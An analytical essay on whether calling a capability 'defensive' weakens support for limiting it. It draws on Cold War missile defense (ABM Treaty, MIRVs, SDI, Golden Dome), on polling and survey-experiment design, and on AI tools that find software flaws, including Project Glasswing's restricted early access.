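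The defensive argument seems to have had influence inside the Soviet government. In a record published by the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents, a Soviet official privately tells an American that Moscow had debated the question at length. He says opponents of an agreement, apparently in the military, could raise technical points that diplomats could not dispute. He also thinks Johnson was wrong to ask McNamara to present his case to so many people. This is one man's account, but it suggests that the defensive framing delayed limits without ruling them out.

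McNamara made his best-known public argument against a missile shield in September 1967. If the United States built a heavy one, he said, the Soviets would be motivated to "so increase their offensive capability as to cancel out our defensive advantage". According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), he called this the "action-reaction phenomenon". In the same speech he announced a lighter system aimed at Chinese missiles, and insisted that this did not make an agreement with Moscow any less urgent. But an interceptor that can hit a Chinese warhead can also hit a Soviet one, so Soviet planners had to either trust his account of the system's purpose or judge it by its size.

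### The American answer to Moscow's shield

The best-documented reaction to a missile defense in this period was American. Earlier plans for getting past Soviet interceptors relied on decoys and on chaff, clouds of material that confuse radar. According to the National Academies, McNamara came to favor missiles that carried several warheads, each sent to a different target. These warheads are called multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles, or MIRVs. There was some doubt about whether decoys would work, but none that a heavy MIRV attack would overwhelm any defense then possible.

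McNamara was reacting to a Soviet shield that mostly did not exist. In a later essay, *Long Road to Reykjavik*, he described the assumption that the Soviets would extend the Moscow system across the whole country as "reasonable--but perhaps incorrect". Time's *The ABM* counted perhaps 75 interceptors around Moscow, compared with a reported plan for more than 5,000. American planners had little choice but to guess what Moscow would do, since new missiles take years to build. Even a modest defense has this drawback, because a rival prepares for the largest version it can imagine.

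However, the Moscow shield was only one reason for MIRVs. Extra warheads also let each missile cover more targets at little extra cost, which appealed to the military regardless of Moscow's defenses. The United States kept installing them after the 1972 treaty removed the original justification.

MIRVs also made a first strike more tempting. Suppose a country puts its 1,000 warheads on 100 missiles, ten to each. If an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying a missile in its silo, 200 warheads could wipe out nearly all 1,000. If each missile carried only one warhead, the attacker would need 2,000. MIRVs, an answer to missile defense, therefore made both sides' land-based forces more vulnerable, and they remained after most of the defenses had gone.

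### The 1972 treaty and the warhead counts

The two governments eventually negotiated on both kinds of weapons. Nazarkin (2021), a former Soviet arms negotiator, recalls that they talked for a year and a half before agreeing, in May 1971, to seek a permanent treaty on missile defense along with some restrictions on offensive weapons. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty in May 1972. It banned nationwide defenses and allowed each country two sites with at most 100 interceptors each, one to protect the capital and one to protect a missile base. In 1974 they cut the limit to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow, and the United States chose to defend missiles in North Dakota. The United States shut its site down soon after it became operational.

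Neither permitted site threatened the other side's deterrent much. One hundred interceptors is more than the 80 in the example, but interceptors of that era could cover only a limited area, and defending a missile field makes it easier for a country to retaliate. The treaty thus allowed defenses where they did little to undermine the rival's second strike, which is a more precise rule than allowing or banning "defensive" weapons.

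The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not stop the growth of offensive forces. A companion agreement froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, and both sides added warheads.

| | 1972 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| US long-range warheads | about 5,700 | about 10,600 (1990) |
| Soviet long-range warheads | about 2,500 | about 10,300 (1990) |
| All US nuclear warheads | about 26,500 | about 23,300 (1986) |
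| All Soviet nuclear warheads | about 14,500 | about 40,000 (1986) |

The American totals come from declassified government figures and the Soviet totals from outside estimates. The 1990 figures follow the counting rules of the START treaty, which the two countries were then negotiating. The American total fell because the United States retired many short-range weapons. The number of American long-range warheads, which a Soviet missile defense would have had to stop, nearly doubled, and the number of Soviet long-range warheads roughly quadrupled.

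Supporters of missile defense can fairly cite this table. If shields drove the arms race, banning them should have slowed it, but warheads multiplied anyway. The treaty's defenders answer that the buildup would have been much worse if each side had also been trying to defeat a nationwide shield, though this can't be tested. The National Security Archive takes a middle position, that the treaty prevented a race in missile defenses and "may have marginally reduced" the offensive competition. That seems about right. Missile defense was one of several causes of the buildup, and the others, including MIRVs and the wish to destroy the other side's missiles in their silos, were enough to keep it going.

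### Reagan's shield and its critics

In March 1983 President Reagan announced a research program to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". It became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which explored lasers and other weapons in space. Some of its supporters made the same argument as the critics of missile defense, but with the two countries' roles reversed. The Heritage Foundation's *While Opposing Reagan's SDI, Moscow Pushes Its Own Star Wars* warned that the Soviet Union might suddenly abandon the ABM Treaty and build a national shield. A Soviet first strike would then destroy much of the American force, and the shield would stop many of the surviving missiles. On this view, the United States needed its own defense because a one-sided Soviet defense would be so dangerous.

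Critics of missile defense usually argued that it would not work, but the political scientist Charles Glaser, who later worked with Kaufmann on measuring the offense-defense balance, asked whether countries should want a shield that did. In "Why Even Good Defenses May Be Bad" (1984), he concluded that even near-perfect defenses on both sides might leave them less secure than mutual vulnerability. Ten more warheads hardly matter when each side can already land 5,000 on the other, but when neither can land any, ten that get through could destroy ten cities. Each side then has to worry about every small improvement in the other's missiles, so the arms race could be more intense with excellent shields than without them. Glaser also thought that the superpowers might be readier to fight a conventional war if they no longer feared a nuclear one.

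Glaser's argument assumes that mutual vulnerability will continue to prevent nuclear attacks. If a commander launches ten missiles by mistake, or a country with a handful of warheads attacks, 80 good interceptors might save every target. Defenders of limited missile defense have relied on such cases ever since. These are good arguments, and a critic has to weigh the lives a small defense could save in an accident against the chance that it makes a large war more likely.

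In February 1985, Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to Reagan, proposed tests for deciding whether a shield was worth having. It had to work, and it had to survive an attack on itself. Satellites that were easy to shoot down would give an enemy a reason to start a war by attacking them. The shield also had to be "cost-effective at the margin", meaning that adding defenses should cost less than the extra weapons needed to overcome them, because otherwise the rival would build more missiles. The same commercial approach had shocked Kosygin at Glassboro.

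The interceptor example shows a gap in Nitze's cost test. Against a full attack, one extra warhead cancels one interceptor, so the defense passes only if an interceptor costs less than a warhead. But if A's first strike would destroy 90% of the warheads B adds, B must buy ten warheads to offset each interceptor. An interceptor that costs five times as much as a warhead would then fail the test as protection against a full attack, but it would still cost a country planning to strike first half as much as its rival's response. The gap closes only if B puts its new warheads somewhere safe from a first strike.

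### Did SDI help to bring about the cuts?

Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev met in Reykjavik, Iceland, in October 1986. They discussed eliminating all ballistic missiles within ten years, and at one point all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev insisted that the United States confine SDI research and testing to the laboratory for a decade. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement. Fourteen months later they signed a treaty eliminating their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles, and in 1991 Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush signed START, which cut long-range forces.

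Some historians, including John Lewis Gaddis, give SDI part of the credit. They argue that it frightened Soviet leaders, who knew their economy could not match it, and made them more willing to bargain. Gorbachev's behavior at Reykjavik gives this some support. He offered very deep cuts in exchange for limits on a program that had produced no working weapons, so he evidently took it seriously.

But SDI also blocked a deal at the same meeting. The agreements came after Gorbachev stopped insisting on limits to SDI, which he did for the intermediate-range treaty in 1987 and for START in 1989. The physicist Pavel Podvig, who studied Soviet archival documents, found little sign that SDI pushed Moscow toward concessions. Soviet officials approved research programs of their own in response, and their experts concluded that they could defeat an American shield with cheaper countermeasures. Gorbachev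 also had other reasons to cut weapons, including a weak economy and a wish for better relations with the West. SDI may have helped by making Soviet leaders uneasy about an expensive new competition, but there is little evidence that it was decisive.

### After the treaty

President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect in June 2002. He wanted defenses against small attacks by hostile states such as North Korea. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security.

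In June 2002, the day after the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty took effect, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. Russia had already linked the two treaties in 2000, when its parliament made its approval of START II conditional on the survival of the ABM Treaty. But START II had never entered into force, and Russia had other reasons to dislike it.

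The number of warheads fell, whereas a simple action-reaction theory would predict a rise. Weeks before the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty took effect, Putin and Bush signed a treaty to reduce each country's deployed long-range warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200. New START, signed in 2010, lowered the limit to 1,550. The United States had only 44 interceptors, based in Alaska and California, to stop long-range missiles. If 10% of 1,550 Russian warheads, or 155, survived a first strike and the United States fired four interceptors per warhead, it could stop at most 11.

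The hardest case to judge is the six new weapons that Putin announced in 2018. Lamb and Grego (2026), in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, report that he presented them as a direct response to the American withdrawal. That motive is plausible because several of the weapons, including a maneuvering glider, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone, are easiest to understand as ways around a missile defense. But Soviet engineers had begun work on a gliding weapon in the 1980s, and a government that wants new weapons for prestige has reason to blame its rival. The announcement is also weak evidence of what Russia can use. Cole (2026), in *What happened to Putin's six nuclear super weapons?*, cites reports of delays and technical problems with some of the weapons. Russia did pursue them, but the claim that the withdrawal was the cause rests largely on Russia's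 word.

### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a much larger shield, now called Golden Dome, to protect the United States against missiles from any adversary, including Russia and China. The order also calls for ways to defeat an enemy's missiles before launch. In the interceptor example, A's first strike destroys missiles on the ground, and Golden Dome classes that ability as defense, along with the interceptors.

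China and Russia made this connection in May 2025. Their leaders' *Joint Statement by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) calls the program "deeply destabilizing". It describes a first strike followed by missile defenses used against "a radically weakened retaliatory strike", which is the case where 20 warheads arrive. Liang (2025), in *China, Russia Sharpen 'Golden Dome' Missile Defense Critique*, reads the statement as an accusation that Washington is deliberately seeking a first-strike capability. Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, repeated the criticism in May 2026. According to the Miami Herald, they said the plans contradict the principle that offensive and defensive weapons are linked. McNamara had urged that principle on a reluctant Kosygin in 1967. The United States and Russia have since traded positions, which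 suggests that governments find the link between offense and defense most convincing when the other side has better missile defenses.

American officials have described a narrower program than the order did. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, said in September 2026 that its priority was defending against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack against the homeland". A decapitation attack is a surprise strike on a country's leaders. The first stage would use existing technology and finish by 2028, and the second would use newer technology, such as directed energy weapons, and finish by 2035. Guetlein put the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system able to carry out the whole order would cost $1.2 trillion over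 20 years, and the Pentagon refused to brief the office's analysts on the design.

If the United States builds only the first stage, part of it could be reassuring. Protecting leaders from a surprise attack makes retaliation more certain, as the Soviet site around Moscow did, and a country confident that it can retaliate has less reason to fire early. But Chinese and Russian planners also have to consider the second stage. Lamb and Grego argue that a shield can be both ineffective and dangerous. They see no prospect of a working defense against long-range missiles in the foreseeable future, yet expect adversaries to respond to the program's ambition and budget with more warheads and with weapons that evade or attack the system. The American reaction to the Moscow shield in the 1960s is good evidence for their argument. Brookings' *The right dome for America* (2026) similarly warns that the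 program could cause an arms race without delivering the promised protection.

So far, the reactions attributable to Golden Dome are mostly statements. China's arsenal has grown quickly, to about 600 warheads in 2025 by outside estimates, but researchers found its new missile silo fields in satellite images in 2021, well before Trump's order. China may have built them partly because of earlier American defenses, though its government has not published enough to settle this. New START expired on February 5, 2026, leaving the United States and Russia with no bilateral nuclear arms control agreement for the first time in decades, according to the Arms Control Association. Russia had already suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, so Golden Dome cannot explain the treaty's end either. The expiry does make it easier for Russia to respond to Golden Dome, because Russia can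 now legally add warheads to its existing missiles.

The 2025 statement also claimed that such programs create "hardly surmountable obstacles" to nuclear arms control. In November 2026, while Golden Dome was going ahead, Xi, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (China Military, 2026) does not mention missile defense and, like the Glassboro talks, sets no date for the dialogue.

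## Does a defensive label change what voters and legislators support?

If protective language reliably weakens support for limits, the effect should be visible in the two American fights over missile defense, around 1969 and in the 1980s. Those fights are a good test because few voters studied the strategic case against missile defense, while most Americans heard that their government might be able to stop nuclear bombs from landing on them, a very favorable way to describe a weapon.

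### Bombs in the backyard

The light antimissile system that McNamara announced in 1967 had a protective name, Sentinel, but its interceptors carried nuclear warheads. The main interceptor had a range of about 400 miles, so the Army could have based it far from any city. In *Stopping Sentinel*, the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel argue that sites near cities made sense only if the Pentagon wanted the option of a much larger system later. Eight of the first ten areas on the Army's list were near major cities. Marchers shouted "No bombs in the backyard!", as Time recalled in *Shelving the Safeguard*.

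In Seattle, the Army wanted to put missiles at an old fort that the city had planned to turn into a park. Outside Chicago, it considered the town dump in Westchester. A woman collecting signatures against the missiles said, "We'd rather have the dump." After two physicists from the nearby Argonne National Laboratory spoke at a village meeting in December 1968, all but about 25 of the nearly 400 people there raised their hands against the site.

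Most of these people objected to where the warheads would go, not to defense itself. Some of the Argonne scientists did not oppose a light shield, but none of them saw any reason to put nuclear warheads in a metropolitan area. Senator Henry Jackson of Washington, one of the system's staunchest supporters, came to accept that the Army might find a site outside Seattle. Describing the system as protection still influenced some people. The mayor of Libertyville, a more conservative Chicago suburb that the Army tried next, thought it prudent to trust the people whose profession was defending the country.

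Surveys had found the same split years earlier. *Public Attitudes Towards Active Defense* (Graham, 1986) collects 74 national polls on defenses against nuclear attack. In a 1964 survey, 61% of respondents gave the highest rating to putting interceptors around all the larger American cities, but only 46% did so for their own city or the one nearest them. The share was lower still when interviewers mentioned that the missiles might go off by accident.

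President Nixon took office in January 1969, renamed the missile defense system Safeguard, and moved the first sites to missile fields on the northern plains. The move ended most of the local opposition, but the Senate came much closer to stopping the program than before. In June 1968, according to Voteview, a database of congressional votes, an amendment to withhold money for missile defense lost by 34 to 52. On August 6, 1969, an amendment by Senator Margaret Chase Smith to halt all spending on Safeguard tied 50–50 in Voteview's records, and one that would have allowed research but no deployment lost by 49 to 51. Vice President Spiro Agnew's famous tie-breaking vote against Smith's amendment was unnecessary, as Time pointed out in *Moving Ahead, Nixon Style*, because a tie defeats an amendment.

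Opponents gained 16 votes in 14 months while the program's supporters kept describing it as protection. Its new name, Safeguard, if anything sounded more protective than the old one, Sentinel. The protests probably helped the opponents, as did scientists who argued that the system wouldn't work. The presidency had also changed hands, so Democratic senators, who in 1968 were voting on their own president's program, were voting on Nixon's in 1969. The votes alone aren't enough to tell these causes apart, but they show that half of the Senate was willing to vote against a system called Safeguard.

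The public was more favorable than the Senate, to the extent that it had a view. Harris found in April 1969 that 48% approved of Nixon's decision to go ahead with the program and 25% disapproved. Gallup first asked people whether they had heard of the program and had an opinion, and well under half said yes to both. Of the whole sample, 23% were in favor and 18% against. The Harris survey also found support for slogans on both sides, with 78% agreeing that it was better to be over-prepared than "caught short without proper defenses", and 47% agreeing, against 29% who did not, that the country should concentrate on arms control instead of building more missile systems.

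Support for defense also didn't stop people from supporting a limit on it. In Harris polls, support for an agreement with Moscow to limit ABMs rose from 69% in September 1970 to 74% in February 1972. After Nixon signed the treaty, Harris described it as limiting "nuclear defensive missiles", and 79% approved. The Senate approved it 88 to 2. The two dissenters, James Buckley and James Allen, called the treaty immoral because it gave up an available means of defending the population, according to the U.S. Army's *Senate ratifies ABM Treaty*. This is a direct defensive argument against restraint, and it persuaded almost nobody in the Senate. But the treaty bound both countries and had a Republican president's support. Senators might have been more receptive to the argument if the United States had been giving up its defenses alone.

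### Reagan's speech and the freeze

By the time Reagan announced SDI in March 1983, a large movement was demanding a nuclear freeze, an agreement that both superpowers would stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Santese (2023) describes the movement's strength in *The SDI*, a study of how the program affected it. The House had rejected a freeze resolution by only two votes in August 1982. That November, voters approved the proposal in nine of the ten states that held referendums, with about 60% of the total vote. The White House had already set up a group to counter the campaign, and the group's guidelines called for Reagan to show that he was as worried about nuclear war as the public was.

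Several people around Reagan expected a defensive proposal to win support. In 1979 his adviser Martin Anderson suggested a "protective missile system" in a campaign memo, and thought it would appeal to Americans far more than the prospect of retaliating after an attack. George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, quotes the memo in his memoirs (excerpted by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation) and writes that Reagan's 1983 speech on missile defense provided "a potent argument" against the nuclear freeze movement. Time's *How Reagan Became a Believer* reports that Robert McFarlane, then the deputy national security adviser, worried that the freeze was gaining ground in Congress and thought defensive research would attract support from both parties.

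About two weeks after the speech, Daniel Graham, a retired general who ran a pro-SDI group called High Frontier, wrote to the White House that Reagan had thrown the "nuke-freeze" camp into "some disarray". His letter is in the Reagan Library's *High Frontier (2 of 2)* folder. He was a lobbyist asking for a meeting, so his assessment is weak evidence. Shultz insists the vision was Reagan's own and went back years. Reagan may well have believed in the shield and also announced it when it was most useful.

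The speech made the shield look like a better answer than a freeze to the fear that drove the movement. Reagan argued directly that a freeze would make Americans less secure. Later in the speech, in the passage published as *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative* (Reagan, 1983), he described decades of deterrence as "stability through offensive threat". A freeze would have left that threat in place on both sides. Santese thinks Reagan borrowed the movement's language to win over its supporters, and at least partly succeeded.

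However, the House passed a freeze resolution on May 4, six weeks after the speech, by 278 to 149. Democrats had gained 26 seats since the 1982 vote, so the improvement is weak evidence about Reagan's persuasiveness either way. Votes on amendments are slightly more informative. According to Papers Past's *Decks cleared for N-arms freeze plea*, the House voted 215 to 209 the week before the speech against letting Reagan choose between a freeze and his own arms proposal. In May, it voted 221 to 203 for an amendment under which a freeze would lapse unless arms reductions followed within a set time. Twelve members changing sides would account for the difference, but the two amendments had different terms, and the administration had been lobbying hard throughout.

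The resolution was also non-binding, and NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* reported that the Senate was unlikely to approve it. In October the Republican-controlled Senate set aside a similar measure by 58 votes to 40. The freeze would probably have failed there even without SDI.

### Why did the movement fade?

Santese's best evidence is that the freeze campaign added SDI to its fact sheets but organized no public events specifically about it, because its leaders found it hard to mobilize people against a research project. Sentinel's opponents could point to the town dump where the warheads would go, but SDI's opponents had no such place to point to, and the program's most alarming consequences were decades away. Supporters called both systems defensive, so this difference may have mattered more than the label.

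Santese also notes that Gallup asked its last question about the freeze in September 1984 and then turned to questions about SDI. This strongly suggests that the subject of debate had changed, but pollsters follow the news, and there were reasons besides SDI for coverage to shift away from the freeze.

- **Negotiations.** Reagan had proposed cuts in long-range weapons in May 1982, ten months before the SDI speech, partly to answer the same public anxiety. Soviet negotiators walked out of the Geneva talks in late 1983, but the two governments agreed in January 1985 to start new ones. People who had wanted the superpowers to talk now had some of what they had asked for.
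- **Missiles in Europe.** The campaign put much of its effort into stopping new American missiles in Western Europe. The first ones arrived in late 1983, and the defeat would have discouraged activists whatever Reagan had said about shields.
- **The 1984 election.** Walter Mondale, the Democratic candidate, supported a freeze and lost 49 states. Santese reads this as confirmation that Reagan had calmed fears of nuclear war. But the economy was growing quickly, and few voters choose a president on one issue.

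Santese herself mentions the general change in Reagan's attitude toward Moscow alongside SDI. I can only roughly estimate the program's own share, because we can't know what would have happened without the 1983 speech, but SDI seems to have contributed to the decline without being necessary for it.

The election did produce one striking result in SDI's favor. After the second presidential debate, Harris asked viewers who had done better, and Reagan led Mondale by 47% to 37%. On whether to go ahead with "Star Wars", he led by 57% to 23%. In the same month, CBS and The New York Times asked whether the system would make Americans more secure or just speed up the arms race, and 48% chose the arms race while 31% chose security. Evidently, a politician can win a debate about a defensive system even when many people suspect it will have bad effects.

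Congress kept funding SDI but restricted how Reagan could pursue it. In 1988 the House voted 252 to 159 to ban tests that would violate the ABM Treaty, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *House Votes 'Star Wars' Limits*.

### A thirty-point difference in wording

Between April 7 and April 12, 1983, about two weeks after the speech, three polling teams asked national samples of roughly 1,250 to 1,500 adults about Reagan's proposal.

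| Poll | What interviewers asked about | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS/New York Times | Whether the country "should try to develop" a defensive system, after a short argument for each side | 67% | 25% |
| ABC/Washington Post | Developing "such defensive weapons" to shoot down enemy missiles | 54% | 37% |
| Harris | "Spending billions of dollars" on an outer space defense system using laser and particle beams | 36% | 58% |

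Each figure has a sampling error of about three points, so a 31-point gap can't be due to chance. Graham concludes that the public supported the system when questions emphasized defense in general, but not when they emphasized cost or nuclear weapons. This fits the table, but all three questions described the system as defensive in some way. The Harris interviewers had also just read out several statements, including one that the technology could easily lead to "new and frightening space wars". Because the polls differ in several ways at once, we can't tell from them how much the defensive wording alone affected support.

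A September 1984 poll by Abt Associates is more useful because it asked the same people about several versions of a defensive system. About 80% supported trying to build one against nuclear missiles and bombers. If the system stopped only 90% of them and used no nuclear explosives, support was 57%. If it stopped the same share but did use nuclear explosives, support was 13 points lower, at 44%, with 48% opposed. Everyone had heard the word "defensive" at the start, so the label didn't stop people from reacting to details. Even so, most voters never hear those details, and politicians can quote the 80% figure.

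The Reagan administration thought the name "Star Wars" was hurting support for its missile defense program. According to a White House paper from the mid-1980s, now in the Reagan Library (2024) collection, the press had popularized the name, and opposition increased when surveys used it. Public polls give this claim only mixed support. In May 1985, Yankelovich asked whether "the so-called Star Wars defense system" was a good idea, and respondents said yes by 51% to 35%. In July, ABC and The Washington Post used both the program's official name and its nickname but asked about "space-based weapons", after giving arguments on each side, and 53% disapproved. Calling the system a defense or a weapon may matter more than using the nickname, although these polls also differ in timing and wording.

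ABC and The Washington Post asked an identically worded question in July and November, and approval rose from 41% to 55%. Anyone comparing two differently worded polls from different months could easily mistake such a change for an effect of framing.

### Did support for the shield reduce support for limits?

People can like a defense and still want to limit it, so approval of SDI is weak evidence of whether they support restraint. A few pollsters asked about limits directly.

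In May 1983 Gallup told people that under a freeze neither country could develop its anti-nuclear defenses further, and asked whether they would continue to favor one. Of those who answered, 63% said they would and 23% said they would now oppose it. The wording assumes that the person already favored a freeze. If Gallup asked only supporters, the defensive objection turned nearly a quarter of them against the freeze, which is a lot for a single sentence, but most still favored it.

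In April 1984 the firm Penn & Schoen asked what should happen to defensive space weapons if the superpowers negotiated a freeze, and 54% wanted development to continue, while 35% wanted to abandon it. Graham got the figures from the Committee on the Present Danger, which campaigned for a stronger military, so some caution is appropriate. But the result suggests that voters who support a limit in general may still want to exempt whatever they think of as protection, even if the exempted system is the one that worries the other side most.

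By November 1985, just before Reagan met Gorbachev in Geneva, pollsters were asking people to choose between Star Wars and an arms agreement, and majorities in two polls took opposite sides on nearly the same trade. CBS and The New York Times asked whether to develop Star Wars and give up negotiations, or negotiate a reduction in missiles and give up Star Wars. Respondents chose negotiation by 53% to 33%. ABC and The Washington Post first said that Reagan considered space-based weapons essential, then asked whether the United States should stop developing them if that were the only way to get an arms agreement. Respondents said no by 52% to 41%.

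In a Los Angeles Times poll of roughly 2,000 people that month, 61% favored an agreement to outlaw all military weapons in outer space, and 58% said that the United States should develop SDI. Because those shares add up to 119%, at least 19% must have said yes to both. Some may have thought of SDI as a bargaining chip, or as research that would never become a weapon. Others probably didn't connect a "strategic defense initiative" with "military weapons". Graham declined to force a consistent interpretation on answers like these, saying that this would take further analysis and polls designed for the purpose.

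The most extreme defensive wording applied to a treaty came from the pollster Arthur Finkelstein in February 1985. He asked whether people knew that Washington had signed a treaty with Moscow "not to protect Americans" from Soviet missiles, and 83% said no. The White House paper reports that 83% of Americans did not know of the ABM Treaty, apparently the same result. When another firm described the treaty neutrally that September, 64% were unaware of it. After its interviewers explained that supporters thought the treaty made the world safer because neither side could attack without being destroyed in return, 48% preferred to keep it and 37% preferred to develop Star Wars. Finkelstein's wording made a mutual limit sound like a decision to abandon Americans, and voters who had never heard of the treaty would have had little reason to doubt it.

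### Experiments on weapons and AI

When polls differ in wording, date and pollster, any of these could explain a difference in their results. A survey experiment avoids this by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of the same question, so any difference in their answers beyond chance comes from the version.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz ran two such experiments on Americans' views of autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016) reports that support for developing these weapons rose significantly when people learned that other countries or armed groups were developing them. People were also much more willing to support using the weapons to protect American troops. Earlier surveys that found wide opposition had asked about the weapons without any context.

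Horowitz's results cover both parts of the defensive argument as the public hears it, that rivals are building the technology anyway and that it will protect our side. They are therefore the closest experimental evidence that the argument works, but they fall short in two ways. First, they concern an openly offensive tool, a weapon used against an enemy to protect soldiers, which is very different from a hospital's security software. Second, learning that a rival is building a weapon gives people a reason to change their minds, whereas a defensive label only gives the same facts a friendlier name.

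*Adopting AI* (2023), by Horowitz, Lauren Kahn, Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider, used representative surveys of American adults from 2018 and 2020 to compare attitudes to autonomous vehicles, surgery, weapons and cyber defense. People familiar with AI were more likely to support every application except weapons. Cyber defense thus followed the same pattern as surgery and cars, as someone worried about defensive framing would expect. But cyber defense and weapons are different technologies, so the comparison can't show how support would change if the same system were described as a defense or as a weapon.

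Neither study tested whether calling an AI system defensive lowers support for limiting it. An experiment could test this using the FreeBSD case. All participants would read that a company has built an AI system that finds flaws in software. The text would call it a "cyber defense system" for a random half of them and a "software analysis system" for the rest. A random half of each group would also read that attackers could use the system to break into computers. Participants would then say whether they supported a six-month delay before release, access for selected organizations only, a ban, and an agreement with China that limited both countries.

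Showing the sentence about attackers to only some people would help separate two explanations. If the word "defense" lowers support for a delay only among people who have not read that sentence, they are mistaking a claim about purpose for a claim about the capability, and better information should fix the problem. If it lowers support equally in both groups, information won't be enough. Asking about four limits matters because the SDI polls suggest that people might accept a mutual agreement but reject a delay that binds only their own side.

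The experiment would need to be large. Suppose that opinion is close to evenly divided and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* between two versions, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The number of people who must read each version is roughly

2 × 7.85 × 0.25 / *d*²

which is about 1,570 for a difference of five percentage points. Finding out whether the sentence about attackers changes the label's effect by five points takes twice as many per version, or about 12,600 people across all four. A survey of 1,000 people that found no effect would say very little.

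Testing legislators is harder because there are so few of them. With 200 congressional staff members, 100 for each of two versions, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more. Staff also hear from lobbyists, scientists and constituents before a vote, and a paragraph in a survey can't reproduce those influences. In 1969 they led the Senate to split evenly on a system that more of the public supported than opposed.

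## Do AI tools that find software flaws favor defenders?

Whether a capability helps defenders is easier to check in software than it was with missiles. Public databases record when a company disclosed a vulnerability, which products had it and often who found it, and security agencies list the vulnerabilities that attackers have used. Since April 2026 there has also been something close to an experiment, because Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to some companies and not to others. Thomas Mosk's *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) uses that difference to measure what defenders gained.

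### From flaw to patch and from flaw to attack

A defender has to find a vulnerability, confirm that it is real, write and test a patch, and get people to install it. An attacker has to find the vulnerability, build an exploit and use it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) points out that the defender's process is longer because a company must make sure its patch doesn't break anything, while an attacker only needs an exploit that works. Attackers can also find a vulnerability by comparing the program's code before and after a patch.

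AI helps both attackers and defenders find software flaws faster. It also makes some flaws easier to confirm. Memory-safety flaws, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't, tend to crash the program, so a model can test its own guesses about where they are. Models can write patches too, but they also speed up attacks. Building an exploit used to take a skilled person weeks, and Mythos Preview built the FreeBSD exploit in a few hours.

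Most of the steps that AI speeds up least fall to defenders. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), an expert consultation, explains that monitoring systems, checking alerts and deploying patches often require several teams to coordinate, and that those teams must avoid disrupting the systems they protect. A hospital, for example, can't restart all its computers whenever a patch arrives.

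Suppose that without AI, a defender needs 40 days to find a flaw, confirm it and produce a tested patch, and owners need another 30 days to install the patch everywhere. An attacker who starts at the same time also needs 40 days to find the same flaw and build an exploit. Now suppose AI makes everything except installation ten times faster.

| Who has AI | Attack possible from | Last machine patched | Days open to attack |
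|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | day 40 | day 70 | 30 |
| Both sides | day 4 | day 34 | 30 |
| Defenders only | day 40 | day 34 | 0 |
| Defenders only, but attackers study the patch | day 14 | day 34 | 20 |

When both sides have AI, the defender finishes 36 days sooner, but the machines stay open to attack for exactly as long as before. If testing speeds up less than tenfold, they stay open longer. Defenders do much better when only they have AI. But the patch comes out on day 4, and in the last row attackers take ten days to turn it into an exploit, so most of the benefit disappears. Installing patches in ten days instead of 30 would cut the exposure to ten days in the first two rows and to zero in the last.

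The example assumes that attackers and defenders look for the same flaw. If attackers would never have found it on their own, the machines were safe from it until the patch revealed it.

Landolt and colleagues build a much more careful version, in which an AI company decides when each side gets a new model, and an attacker and a defender then race over several flaws. Releasing the model to both at once doesn't help defenders and can hurt them. Withholding it from both doesn't help either, because neither side gets ahead. Defenders do best when they get it first, but the company limits the early-access period because waiting costs it money. The speeds in their analysis are estimates from a panel of language models, so the result is an argument about timing, not a forecast.

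Finding flaws faster can also overwhelm the people who fix them, as *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) discusses. Suppose a company can fix 50 flaws a month and learns of 40. If AI triples the reports to 120, the backlog grows by 70 a month and reaches 420 known but unfixed flaws after half a year. The software is no weaker than before, since the flaws already existed, but the list would be very useful to an attacker who stole it, and staff rushing through reports may miss the serious ones. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which patching improves but discovery doesn't, and attackers get ahead by finding flaws that defenders don't know about. Defenders therefore need to improve both discovery and patching.

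### What Project Glasswing changed

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026. Its twelve launch partners, counting Anthropic itself, included Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon's cloud business, the chipmaker NVIDIA, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. The partners could use Mythos Preview to search their own and open-source software for flaws, and some had already been using it for several weeks. IBM joined in May. In June, Anthropic extended access to roughly 150 more organizations in over 15 countries.

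Chinese and Russian companies could not join because Anthropic's terms already barred them from all its models. They are useful for comparison because they went without the model for the whole period. Mosk compares the twelve launch partners and IBM with 267 Chinese firms from October 2025 to September 2026. He compares changes in each group's monthly disclosures rather than totals, because a company like Microsoft publishes far more vulnerabilities than a Chinese router maker in any month. One version adds Russian firms, but they contribute only ten vulnerabilities, so the evidence is almost entirely about China.

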